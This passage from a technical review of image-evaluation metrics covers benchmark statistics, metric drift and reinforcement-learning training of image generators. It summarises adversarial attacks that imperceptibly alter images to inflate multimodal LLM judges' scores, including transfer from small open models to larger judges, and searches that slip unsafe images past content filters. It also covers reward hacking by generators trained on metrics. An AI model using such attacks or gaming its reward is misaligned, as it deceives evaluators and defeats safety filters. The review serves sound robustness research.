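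Flips in full-reference metrics are also harder to interpret, because an added change can move an image further from its reference. If two distorted images were almost equally close to the reference before the change, a flip might be correct. Ghildyal and Liu used only samples with a unanimous human choice, which makes that explanation unlikely for most of their flips.

### Whether deliberate attacks matter for honest evaluation

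The main objection to this evidence is that someone designed the changes to shift the metrics. Researchers who compare two generators in good faith don't do this, and random changes rarely have nearly as large an effect. An FID of 7,929 is therefore no guide to the size of the error in an ordinary table of FIDs. Tests with fixed changes, such as different resizing methods, are better evidence of that.

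Some evaluations do have real adversaries. Antsiferova and colleagues mention developers who compete for places in public benchmarks. They also mention image search, where Microsoft's Bing has used picture quality as one factor in its rankings. Video encoders already have settings that optimise VMAF. Content filters are another target. Croce and colleagues tested filters that detect sexual or otherwise unsafe images by their similarity to known examples. CLIP and DreamSim, a similarity metric built from several networks, were more than 90% accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy fell below 40% when a search altered unsafe images by up to 8 levels to make them pass as safe.

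Training an image model on a similarity metric can also amount to an unintended attack on the metric. Kettunen and colleagues call this "a potential adversarial situation". The calculation is largely the same as in PGD. Backpropagation finds the direction in which each colour value should move to improve the score, then continues into the generator's weights. It does not distinguish changes that improve the picture from changes that only improve the score.

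A generator has less freedom than PGD because it produces every image with the same weights, which cannot store a separate change for each. The StyleGAN2 experiment suggests that this limit matters, because a search restricted to the generator's input raised FID by about 29 points, while a search over pixels raised it by thousands, though on different photographs. Universal patterns suggest an easier route, since a generator would only have to learn one faint texture and add it to every image. To find out whether generators learn such shortcuts, researchers would have to train them on a metric and have people judge the results.

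## Optimised changes to scores given by multimodal judges

Text-to-image researchers increasingly score pictures with multimodal judges, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, that accept both images and text. Such a judge can fail by changing its score when nothing visible has changed, or by giving the same score when the image contains an error that people can see.

VQAScore uses the probability that such a model answers "Yes", while TIFA and DSG use the model's answers to a list of questions. A simpler method is to ask the model for a rating. The instruction contains the prompt and a scale, and software extracts the number from the model's reply. VIEScore, the judge prompt of T2I-CompBench++ and the one that Hwang and colleagues used all work this way. Because the model writes a specific number, a slight shift in its probabilities usually leaves the rating unchanged but occasionally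 moves it a whole step, much as it occasionally flips a yes/no answer.

### Random and optimised changes to the same images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested all six methods on 750 DALL-E 3 images. They ran each method on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The strongest attack used the models' weights, could alter each colour value by up to 8 levels, and was designed only to raise scores.

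The table shows average scores out of 100 and how they changed. The last column divides the attack's gain by 100 minus the original average, because a score that starts at 89 can't rise by 35 points.

| Model | Scoring method | Original score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Strongest attack | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VQAScore | 63.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | +35.6 | 96% |
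| LLaVA-1.5 | DSG | 87.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 | +10.7 | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TIFA | 84.8 | −0.1 | −1.2 | +9.2 | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VIEScore | 89.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | T2I-CompBench++ | 84.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +4.0 | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Prompt from Hwang and colleagues | 84.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VQAScore | 75.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 | +13.6 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | DSG | 82.4 | −0.1 | −3.5 | +14.3 | 81% |
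| Qwen2.5-VL | TIFA | 87.8 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +8.7 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VIEScore | 82.0 | +0.6 | −7.2 | +11.2 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | T2I-CompBench++ | 83.4 | −0.2 | −9.7 | +11.2 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Prompt from Hwang and colleagues | 81.0 | +0.8 | −12.0 | +13.0 | 68% |

Random noise changed no average by more than a point. The attack raised the average VQAScore on LLaVA-1.5 by 35.6 points, to 98.6. At that average, at most 21 of the 750 images can have scored below 50, so the metric barely separated good matches from bad ones. The gain is more than twice the gap that Zhang and Wan found between Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, although they used other prompts and possibly another VQA model.

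The noise figures are net shifts, in which rises and falls cancel. In the one-level test, Zhang and Wan measured a mean absolute change of 0.44 points for VQAScore, and noise may have changed the scores of single images by more than that. When an attack raises every score, no changes cancel. The table therefore probably exaggerates the difference between noise and attack for a single image, but not for a benchmark average.

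The size of the gain also depends on the search. Three attacks that Wang and colleagues adapted from other tasks changed LLaVA's VQAScore by between −1.1 and +1.1 points, and a fourth raised it by 16.8. The metric might have seemed robust if only the first three had been tried. The strongest attack relies on yes/no questions like those in VQAScore and DSG, so a search aimed directly at the ratings might raise them further than the table shows.

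Wang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but report no test with viewers. SEGA's changes, made to fool quality metrics, were nearly the same size and noticeably lowered SSIM. On Qwen2.5-VL, the gains levelled off above a budget of about 12 levels. The experiment doesn't show what an optimiser could achieve with a budget of one level.

### Ratings that hardly move

VIEScore on LLaVA-1.5 looks like the most robust combination in the table, but probably because LLaVA-1.5 gives nearly every picture a similar high rating. Its average stayed between 88.9 and 89.9 across ten kinds of altered image, including blurred ones and ones with boxes drawn around objects. Qwen2.5-VL's average fell by 7.2 points under the same blur and instruction. A judge that rates nearly every picture alike is hard to manipulate but of little use. The spread of ratings across images would show whether LLaVA-1.5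 does this, but the published figures are averages.

Qwen2.5-VL was right to give blurred images lower scores if it was judging overall quality, because blur makes a picture worse. If it was judging only whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for, mild blur should make little difference unless it hides a detail. VQAScore measures only that match, and it still fell by 8.0 points.

The choice of test images also matters, because a test on good images can understate how much a bad image's score can rise. When Hwang and colleagues wrote the generation prompt across each picture, average ratings from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 rose by 39% to 110%, depending on the type of scene. Wang and colleagues used the same model and rating prompt with a translucent text overlay, and the average fell by 0.6 points out of 100. The fainter text may explain part of the difference,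 but starting scores probably matter too. Hwang and colleagues had deliberately generated many pictures that didn't fit their prompts, so their ratings started low, while Wang and colleagues' started at 80.

### Visible errors that leave the score unchanged

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite failure with a benchmark called Focus. It contains 4,089 altered outputs, of which 3,097 have a deliberate error and 992 have a harmless change that should not lower the score. Just over half are images (1,844 flawed and 519 harmless). An image model generated a good picture for each prompt, then edited it, for instance turning a red car blue. Human annotators checked each pair and rejected errors that were too obvious.

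What counts as a missed error depends on the scoring method. When a judge rates one image at a time, it misses an error if it gives the good and flawed versions the same rating. When it compares the two, it misses the error if it fails to pick the good one. When it is given the good image as a reference, it misses the error if it gives the flawed one full marks. The table gives detection rates for images, averaged over Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The last column gives the share of harmless edits that also affected the result.

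| Scoring method | Errors detected, average | Errors detected, lowest to highest judge | Harmless edits that affected the result, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, plain request | 48% | 45–54% | 38% |
| One image, listed criteria | 61% | 54–67% | 51% |
| One image, criteria and grading scale | 62% | 52–68% | 54% |
| Two images, plain request | 67% | 64–69% | 72% |
| Two images, listed criteria | 77% | 74–82% | 86% |
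| One image with a reference | 73% | 70–78% | 66% |

When simply asked for a rating, the judges detected only 48% of the errors. That figure is generous, because it counts any change in the rating as a detection, even a rise. Harmless edits also changed the rating in 38% of cases, so much of the apparent detection may only show that the ratings are unstable.

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two images on listed criteria, which gave the highest detection rate, 77%. Random guessing would pick the good image at most about half the time, so the judges were responding to a real difference between the pictures. That difference need not be the error, because the judges also failed to treat a harmlessly edited copy as equal to the original in 86% of cases. They may partly have been reacting to traces of the editing. Comparisons seem better suited to picking the better of two clearly different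 images than to deciding whether two images are equally good.

Comparisons are even less reliable when the images are very similar. *VLIC* (2025), which used a multimodal judge to train image compression, found that the judge's verdict could change when the same two reconstructions appeared in reverse order. To express the uncertainty in single ratings, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) calculated calibrated ranges around judges' scores. For aesthetics and natural images, a range covered about 40% of the scale. A shift of 13 points could fall within that range for one picture, yet it would still change a benchmark average if every picture shifted the same way.

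In Focus, physically implausible details, such as shadows that point towards the light, were the hardest errors to detect, both in single ratings and in comparisons. Incoherent scenes, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. Errors in lettering, such as "COEFEE" on a shop sign, were particularly hard to detect when the judge had a reference image.

Some of the misses are excusable. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and a small error may not justify taking off a whole point. The annotators also saw both versions side by side and a description of the intended error, while judges giving single ratings had neither. An ordinary viewer might not have found the errors that the annotators confirmed.

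*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) compares metrics with people more directly. In one example, the prompt describes a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. One picture shows a cockroach and one branch, and the other shows a cat and the wrong number of branches. Several kinds of metrics, including multimodal judges, often scored the familiar but wrong picture at least as high as the correct one. Six annotators compared 900 such pairs, and their choices matched the prompts more closely than the metrics' scores did. The correct and incorrect pictures scored nearly the same on standard quality metrics, so a general difference in image quality is unlikely to explain the result.

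General models also struggle to detect visible rendering flaws. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) tested whether several of them, including GPT-4o, could detect each of seven kinds of flaw in generated images. Most results were no better than guessing, except for flawed symbols. Reward models can miss such flaws too.

The same score can rise steeply when an image changes in a way people don't see and stay almost flat when it changes in a way they do. Kettunen and colleagues found both behaviours in LPIPS, which they could raise sharply with a tiny change or hold steady while the picture changed completely. LLaVA-1.5 shows something similar across two scoring methods. An optimised change raised its VQAScore by 35.6 points, and blur left its VIEScore rating almost unchanged. The judges in Focus are different models, and Khan and colleagues did not attack them.

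### Newer and larger judges

The attack raised VQAScore less for Qwen2.5-VL, the newer of the two open models, than for LLaVA-1.5. But it raised Qwen2.5-VL's direct ratings more, by 11 to 13 points compared with 0.7 to 4.0 for LLaVA-1.5. A model that responds more to what is in the picture also gives an attacker more opportunity to change its scores.

Wang and colleagues took the images they had optimised on the 7-billion-parameter versions and scored them with larger models from the same families. VQAScore rose by 13.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.4 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Direct ratings rose by 1.4 to 2.1 points on the LLaVA model and by 3.6 to 6.1 on the Qwen model. On a separate set of images, changes made on LLaVA-1.5 also raised VQAScore by 6.9 points when it was computed with its original model, CLIP-FlanT5. An attacker can therefore raise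 a large judge's scores without access to its weights if a related small model is public.

Images optimised on Qwen2.5-VL raised GPT-5's average ratings by only 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points on the three rating prompts. This evidence is too weak to support Wang and colleagues' description of the result as successful deception. They report no noise test for GPT-5, and random noise alone raised ratings by 0.8 points on both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with the prompt that gave GPT-5 a rise of 0.02. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 is robust either, because the search never had access to its weights. The quality metric WaDIQaM-FR, for example, resisted transferred changes but failed almost completely under a direct attack.

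Larger judges were not reliably harder to manipulate with visible changes. Hwang and colleagues tested seven kinds of irrelevant change, which raised the average rating in 68% of cases for GPT-4o and 65% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Drawing boxes around objects in indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average by 80% and the newer GPT-4.1's by 13%. Telling a judge to disregard superficial changes did little. Brightening images raised GPT-4.1-mini's ratings by 6.2% with that instruction and 5.9% without it.

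The four judges in Focus were among the strongest available in early 2026, and they still missed many errors. The experiments don't cover the stronger models released since. More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues got the best detection for single-image ratings at a medium reasoning setting, and for comparisons the high setting generally did worse than low or medium.

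## Statistical studies of ranking and selection

An error in a score matters once somebody acts on the score, by ranking two generators or by keeping one image and discarding the others. Suppose one generator is truly better than another by *g* points, and the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that a benchmark ranks the two the wrong way round is then

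$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

When a benchmark compares two generators by their average scores on the same *N* prompts, the chance that it ranks the worse one first is about Φ(−Δ/*s*). Here Δ is the true gap between their average scores, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and *s* = σ_d/√*N*, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the score differences on single prompts. The chance is 16% if the true gap equals *s* and 2% if it is twice as large. More prompts make *s* smaller, but they only average out errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If a metric consistently underrates one generator's pictures by enough to reverse the ranking, adding prompts won't correct it.

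### Three random seeds

Zhang and Wan ran their four generators on the same 1,000 captions with three random seeds (42, 3407 and 5096), so each run produced different images. The table gives the gaps between the generators that were closest together. A negative number means the order reversed.

| Metric | Gap | Seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | PixArt-Sigma minus Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
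| CLIPScore | Stable Diffusion XL minus PixArt-Sigma | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CLIPScore | PixArt-Sigma minus Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DSGScore | PixArt-Sigma minus Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

VQAScore ranked the four generators in the same order with every seed. With the third seed, the bottom two swapped places on CLIPScore, and the middle two swapped on DSGScore. Stable Diffusion 3 always came first.

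Zhang and Wan argue that narrow gaps can't fully explain the swaps. With seed 3407, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.13 points on CLIPScore and trailed Stable Diffusion XL by only 0.10, yet it swapped places with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and not with Stable Diffusion XL. But 0.13 was the widest of the three gaps between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaged over the seeds, PixArt-Sigma was 0.05 points from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.12 from Stable Diffusion XL, so the pair that swapped was the closer one on average.

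A swap in rank between seeds doesn't necessarily mean the metric is wrong either, because the images differ and some match their prompts less well. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average VQAScore ranged from 75.79 to 77.32 across the seeds, a spread of 1.53 points. Brightening every image by one level would typically shift an average by less than 0.1 points if the score changes have random signs. The seed is therefore the larger source of random variation in an honest comparison of generators.

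### What a significance test shows

Zhang and Wan also used a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between two generators' scores by its standard error, the *s* in the formula above. With seed 3407, PixArt-Sigma's lead over Stable Diffusion XL on VQAScore (87.16 against 86.01) was statistically significant. Yet PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL on 50%.

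The two results are compatible because the test compares averages, and PixArt-Sigma's wins were larger on average than its losses. If Stable Diffusion XL won by an average of 8 points, for example, PixArt-Sigma must have won by an average of about 10.5. For a single image from one prompt, PixArt-Sigma, the "significantly better" generator, has no better than an even chance of scoring higher. Even Stable Diffusion 3, about 4.5 points ahead of Stable Diffusion XL, scored higher on only 60% of prompts.

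With seed 42, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion XL by 0.84 points on DSGScore, and the test gave a p-value of 0.10. Assuming a two-sided test, the standard error was about 0.51 points, and the per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The lead averaged only 0.29 points over the three seeds. If that is the true gap, a run with new prompts and images would put Stable Diffusion XL ahead about 28% of the time, so one reversal in three runs is unsurprising.

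A significant result also doesn't mean that people would agree with it. CLIPScore rated Stable Diffusion XL significantly above PixArt-Sigma (25.93 against 25.78), the opposite of the VQAScore result, and each metric's order was the same with all three seeds. The two metrics can't both be right about which model's images match their prompts better. Adding prompts would probably make both results more significant, but human judgements are needed to settle which one is wrong.

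### An audit of five caption metrics

Agarwal and colleagues measured how harmless edits shift scores and estimated how often such shifts would reverse a ranking. They tested five metrics that rate captions for a given image: CLIPScore, a related CLIP-based metric called PAC-S, the learned caption metrics UMIC and FLEUR, and a GPT-5 judge that rates captions from 0 to 10. The photographs came from three public collections and mostly showed one prominent object. The captions followed simple templates such as "There is a [object]".

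Some edits turned the photograph upside down, rotated it by 10 degrees, or moved the main object to another corner of the same background. Others left the photograph alone and added an adjective to the caption. Unlike a one-level change, all of these edits are easy to see, so people have to check the claim that they are harmless. Three annotators judged each of 480 pairs of original and edited versions. In 467 pairs, a majority found the caption acceptable for both versions, and in 464 a majority called the two equally good. However, a third of the 480 pairs used blurred images, and only 80 used upside-down ones.

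The table shows the median change for photographs from MSCOCO. The column for moved objects compares the bottom right corner with the top left, and the last two columns compare the caption with a neutral one.

| Metric | Upside down | Object moved | Rotated 10° | "African" added | "Expensive" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +6.9% | +8.3% | +5.1% | −7.0% | −6.2% |
| PAC-S | +7.0% | +8.7% | +4.4% | −6.3% | −5.8% |
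| UMIC | +6.8% | +8.3% | +4.6% | −5.8% | −5.0% |
| FLEUR | +6.6% | +8.4% | +4.8% | −5.2% | −4.6% |
| GPT-5 judge | +6.8% | +8.6% | +4.4% | −5.4% | −4.8% |

The wording results are hard to defend. A metric could reasonably give a lower score for an adjective that a viewer can't verify from the image, but the penalty should then be the same for "American bed" and "African bed". On CLIPScore, adding "American" raised the score by 1.2%. The same pattern, somewhat weaker, appeared in 732 human-written captions.

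Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether damage to the picture could explain why moving an object changed the scores. Blurring the original changed scores much less than moving an object did. Leaving out the images with the most obvious traces of cutting and pasting reduced CLIPScore's median shift only from 8.4% to 8.1%.

### Should an upside-down picture keep its score?

Whether a metric should lower its score when a picture is turned upside down depends on what the metric is for. "There is a dog" is still true of the flipped picture, so a metric that checks only whether the caption is true should return the same score. "A cup on a table" is different, because the flipped picture shows a cup hanging beneath a table. Someone who asks a text-to-image model for a dog also expects it to be the right way up, so a metric for generators could reasonably give the flipped picture a lower score.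 The annotators' verdicts don't rule this out, since they judged how well a caption described a picture, not whether a generator had produced what was asked for.

None of these arguments gives a reason to expect higher scores, but the scores rose. Networks trained mostly on upright photographs might well have given lower ones. It is also odd that five metrics built in different ways rose by almost the same amount, between 6.6% and 7.0%. The paper offers no mechanism for the rise, so the result needs replication.

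### From a shifted score to a rank flip

To turn these shifts into a risk, Agarwal and colleagues imagined two captioning systems separated by a small gap *d*. They drew a score shift for each system at random from the shifts measured on single images. The order flips if the trailing system's shift, δ′, exceeds the leader's shift, δ, by more than the gap:

$$\text{flip risk} = \Pr[\delta' - \delta > d]$$

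When the gap was 0.7% of the scale, the risk from moving an object was 36% for CLIPScore, 37% for PAC-S and 23% for the GPT-5 judge. Turning the image upside down gave a risk of 28% for CLIPScore, and changing the wording gave 12% to 16%.

These percentages apply to single images. A leaderboard averages over many images, so independent shifts largely cancel. If the differences between CLIPScore shifts follow a bell curve, a 36% risk implies a standard deviation of about 2% of the scale. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces that to 0.06%, which makes a gap of 0.7% more than 11 standard deviations. Random shifts would practically never reverse such a ranking. An edit could still reverse it by consistently helping one system more than the other, but the simulation excludes that case because it gives both systems the same distribution of shifts.

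The simulation also treats the two shifts as independent. But both systems would caption the same flipped photograph, so their scores would probably move together, which lowers the risk. The paper's reported risks of above 70% for a gap of 0.3% can't be right. Two independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to fall in either order, so the formula can't exceed 50%.

### The calibrated score

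As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues propose lowering the score of any image and caption whose score is unstable:

$$\text{calibrated score} = S - \lambda\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + \dots)$$

*S* is the original score. Each Δ is the median size of the score change under one family of edits, such as spatial edits, and each *w* is that family's weight. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With a single family of weight 1 and λ at 0.45, roughly the value they chose for CLIPScore, a score of 0.70 with a median change of 0.06 becomes 0.70 − 0.45 × 0.06 = 0.673. They limited λ so that the metric's correlation with UMIC and FLEUR fell by no more than 0.01.

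They report that calibration cut CLIPScore's sensitivity to spatial edits from 5.4% to 2.7%, and the flip risk from moving an object from 36% to 15%. The accuracy of CLIPScore and PAC-S on three collections of human choices between captions changed little, by between −0.8 and +0.9 percentage points.

The formula alone doesn't explain the gain in stability. Flipping a picture twice restores it, so if a family contains only the flip, the original and the flipped version have the same Δ. Both lose the same number of points, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, as would subtracting a fixed amount measured in advance. The reported improvement must therefore depend on how the method combines the edits or computes the penalty. The method also covers only the kinds of edit that someone has thought to measure, which don't include one-level brightening.

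### Choosing the best of 16 identical-looking images

Selection turns random errors into a gain. Suppose a developer makes 16 versions of one image that look exactly alike, scores them all with VQAScore and submits the version with the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = \sigma E_n, \qquad \sigma = 0.44\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 0.55$$

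Here *E_n* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, and 0.44 is the mean absolute change that Zhang and Wan measured after brightening images by one level. For 16 versions of a picture, *E_n* is 1.77 and the score gain is 0.97 points, although the picture is no better.

| Versions | Expected gain in VQAScore |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.97 |
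| 64 | 1.29 |

Doing this for every prompt would raise a generator's average by about one point. With seed 42, PixArt-Sigma leads Stable Diffusion XL by 0.41 points, less than half of that gain. Its lead is about equal to the gain with seed 5096 and slightly larger with seed 3407.

The example assumes that other invisible changes, such as darkening one colour by a level, move scores as much as uniform brightening does, and that the 16 errors are independent. Random noise might move scores less. The example also assumes that the original score has no error. If it does have one, the same measurement implies a σ of 0.39 and a gain of 0.69 points, still more than 0.41.

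A single bell curve doesn't fit all images, because the largest change Zhang and Wan observed, 10.36 points, would lie almost 19 standard deviations from the centre. More plausibly, each image has its own σ, tiny for most and large for a few. The average gain would still be 0.97 points, because each image's gain is proportional to its σ, but most of it would come from a few images. Scores close to 100 have little room to rise, which would reduce the gain.

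Developers normally choose among pictures that really do differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true quality differences among the candidates, in points of score. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent, the real share of the expected gain is

$$\frac{\text{gain in true quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With a τ of 5 points and a σ of 0.55, 99% of the gain is real, so invisible noise hardly matters unless the candidates are about equally good. But a metric can also give wrong scores for visible features, for instance by scoring bright pictures too high. These errors may be as large as the true differences, in which case only half of the gain is real.

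### Best-of-64 selection with real images

Selecting images by score gives people better pictures. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared three preference models as selectors: HPS (an earlier version of HPSv2), PickScore and the paper's own model, ImageReward. For each prompt, each model chose its highest-scoring image from a pool of 64. Annotators then ranked the chosen images together with an ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results below are for prompts written by real users.

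| Selector | ImageReward score of the chosen images | Win rate over the ordinary output | Wins in all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary output) | 0.11 | – | 399 |
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% | 572 |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% | 620 |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% | 676 |

Selecting by ImageReward instead of PickScore nearly doubled the final ImageReward score but raised the win rate by only 1.2 percentage points. The zero point of ImageReward's scale is arbitrary, so the gain over the ordinary output is a better measure than the final score. Selecting by PickScore raised the ImageReward score by 0.60, and selecting by ImageReward raised it by 1.23.

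The win rate understates ImageReward's advantage, since both selectors usually beat an ordinary output. Across all comparisons, including those between selectors, ImageReward had 9% more wins than PickScore. Results were similar on a second set of prompts, which was designed to be difficult. The ImageReward score rose from 0.76 to 1.41, the win rate from 72.7% to 74.4%, and the number of wins by 7%. ImageReward is probably the better selector, but by much less than its own scores suggest.

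The scores are inflated because ImageReward both chose and graded the images. Images it overrates are more likely to be chosen, and they keep their inflated scores when graded. The 0.60 rise for PickScore's choices is more trustworthy because PickScore chose the images without using ImageReward. If the scores are normally distributed and the ordinary output is typical of the pool, the ratio of the two rises also estimates the correlation between the metrics across images for the same prompt, at about 0.49.

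In another test, annotators picked their favourite of eight images for each of 371 prompts. ImageReward ranked the favourite first for 39.6% of prompts, compared with 27.2% for CLIPScore and 12.5% for guessing. When ImageReward chose a different image, some of its choices may have been nearly as good.

The best metric for selecting images also varies with the type of prompt. In a comparison of 12 metrics by Kasaei and colleagues, VQAScore correlated best with human ratings for complex prompts (0.638), ImageReward for textures (0.734) and TIFA for counting (0.526). Scores from question-based metrics cluster near the maximum, so these metrics separate strong candidates poorly. Among such candidates, a score shift too small to matter elsewhere can change which image is selected.

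*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the starting noise for up to 50 steps to raise the combined score from ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, rather than selecting from a fixed pool of images. In user studies, people preferred the results nearly twice as often as those of Stable Diffusion XL. The method deliberately stops short of the highest possible score, because an image with that score could be one that exploits the metrics. Combining four metrics also helps prevent this, since an image that scores too high on one may score low on another.

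### A benchmark that drifted away from human judgement

A metric's errors can also change as generators change. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts that ask for certain objects, colours, numbers and positions. An object detector checks for the objects, and CLIP identifies their colours. When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released over about three years. Three annotators judged each image. The table gives the percentage of images that passed for each generator, ordered roughly by release within each family.

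| Generator | Passed, according to people | Passed, according to GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (medium) | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (large) | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often report improvements of two or three points. The error also changed the ranking. People rated Gemini and Qwen-Image 0.7 points apart, which is within sampling error for 553 prompts, but GenEval scored Gemini six points lower than Qwen-Image. GenEval also ranked Bagel above Gemini, while people rated Bagel more than five points below it.

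Kamath and colleagues trace the drift to the detector's training data, which came from MSCOCO. Dining tables in those photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. GenEval detected no dining table in a newer generator's picture of one. *EPIC (2026)* also provides evidence that GenEval rejects correct images. GenEval failed 227 of the images made with EPIC's method, but GPT-5.5 classified 190 of those as correct. That audit relied on another automatic judge and didn't look for bad images that GenEval had passed.

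VQAScore drifts as well. Kamath and colleagues computed it with three successive versions of the Qwen vision-language model. Each version agreed well with people about generators released before it, and less well about later ones. Agreement fell less with their own metric, Soft-TIFA, which asks a separate question about each of the *N* elements of a prompt and combines the probabilities of the correct answers *a_i*:

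$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

One low probability sharply lowers this geometric mean, which suits a benchmark where an image passes only if every element is right. Soft-TIFA's ranking of the eight generators was close to people's, though it placed Flux.1-dev below both versions of Stable Diffusion 3. Its absolute scores were too high. Gemini scored 44.6 on the new benchmark, while people passed 31.0% of its images.

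Generating more images per prompt reduces random variation but not drift. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimated run-to-run noise on GenEval 2 at about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another with a single image per prompt. Averaging four images cut it to 0.6 and 1.2. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) instead keeps generating new prompts so developers can't tune their models to a fixed list. Its results still depend on the automatic evaluator, and the paper recommends using human evaluation as well.

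## Training experiments that use a metric as the reward

Training applies a metric over hundreds of steps, each building on the last, rather than once as in best-of-N selection. A small error in the metric can therefore grow into a consistent bias in the generator's outputs.

### Gradients or scores alone

In gradient-based training, backpropagation carries the gradient of the score *R* through a generated image *x* into the generator's weights θ:

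$$\nabla_\theta R = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x R(x)$$

ReFL, the training method published with ImageReward, and the later method DRaFT both backpropagate the reward's gradient into the image generator. The reward therefore has to be differentiable, which rules out rewards such as the number of objects a detector finds.

Reinforcement learning needs only the final scores. The generator makes *G* images, and an update raises the probability of those that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest:

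$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

The advantage of image *i*, written *A_i*, measures how far its score is above or below the average. Many current generators always produce the same image from the same starting noise. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two widely used methods, therefore add fresh noise during generation to get different images whose probabilities they can compute.

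Gradient-based training looks more exposed to metric exploitation than reinforcement learning because it follows the same gradient as PGD, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator happens to produce. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this hypothesis to Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024). The paper that introduced DRaFT reported that its models sometimes lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. Neither the hypothesis nor the DRaFT result establishes how large the difference is.

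Training can exploit a metric using only its scores, as it did in all the failures described below. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDRO*, each step used 576 images, so 400 steps required about 230,000 scores, compared with nearly 10,000 for a score-only attack on one image. However, training spreads its scores over thousands of prompts and adjusts one set of weights, so it favours changes that raise the score on almost any prompt, such as a shift in colour.

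### How group normalisation magnifies small differences

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. It computes each advantage within a group of images made for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The full objective also limits the size of each update and can include a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

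*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to the division by the standard deviation. The table shows how this division affects four groups of scores.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.404, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.110 | −1.33, −0.46, 0.44, 1.35 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | 0.001 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
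| 0.704, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | 0.001 | 1.34, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 |

The group with tiny score differences gets the same advantages as the group with large ones. Adding 0.004 to the first score barely matters in the group with large differences, but in the other group it moves that image from worst to best. Brightening an image by one level changed VQAScore, which runs from 0 to 1, by about that much on average.

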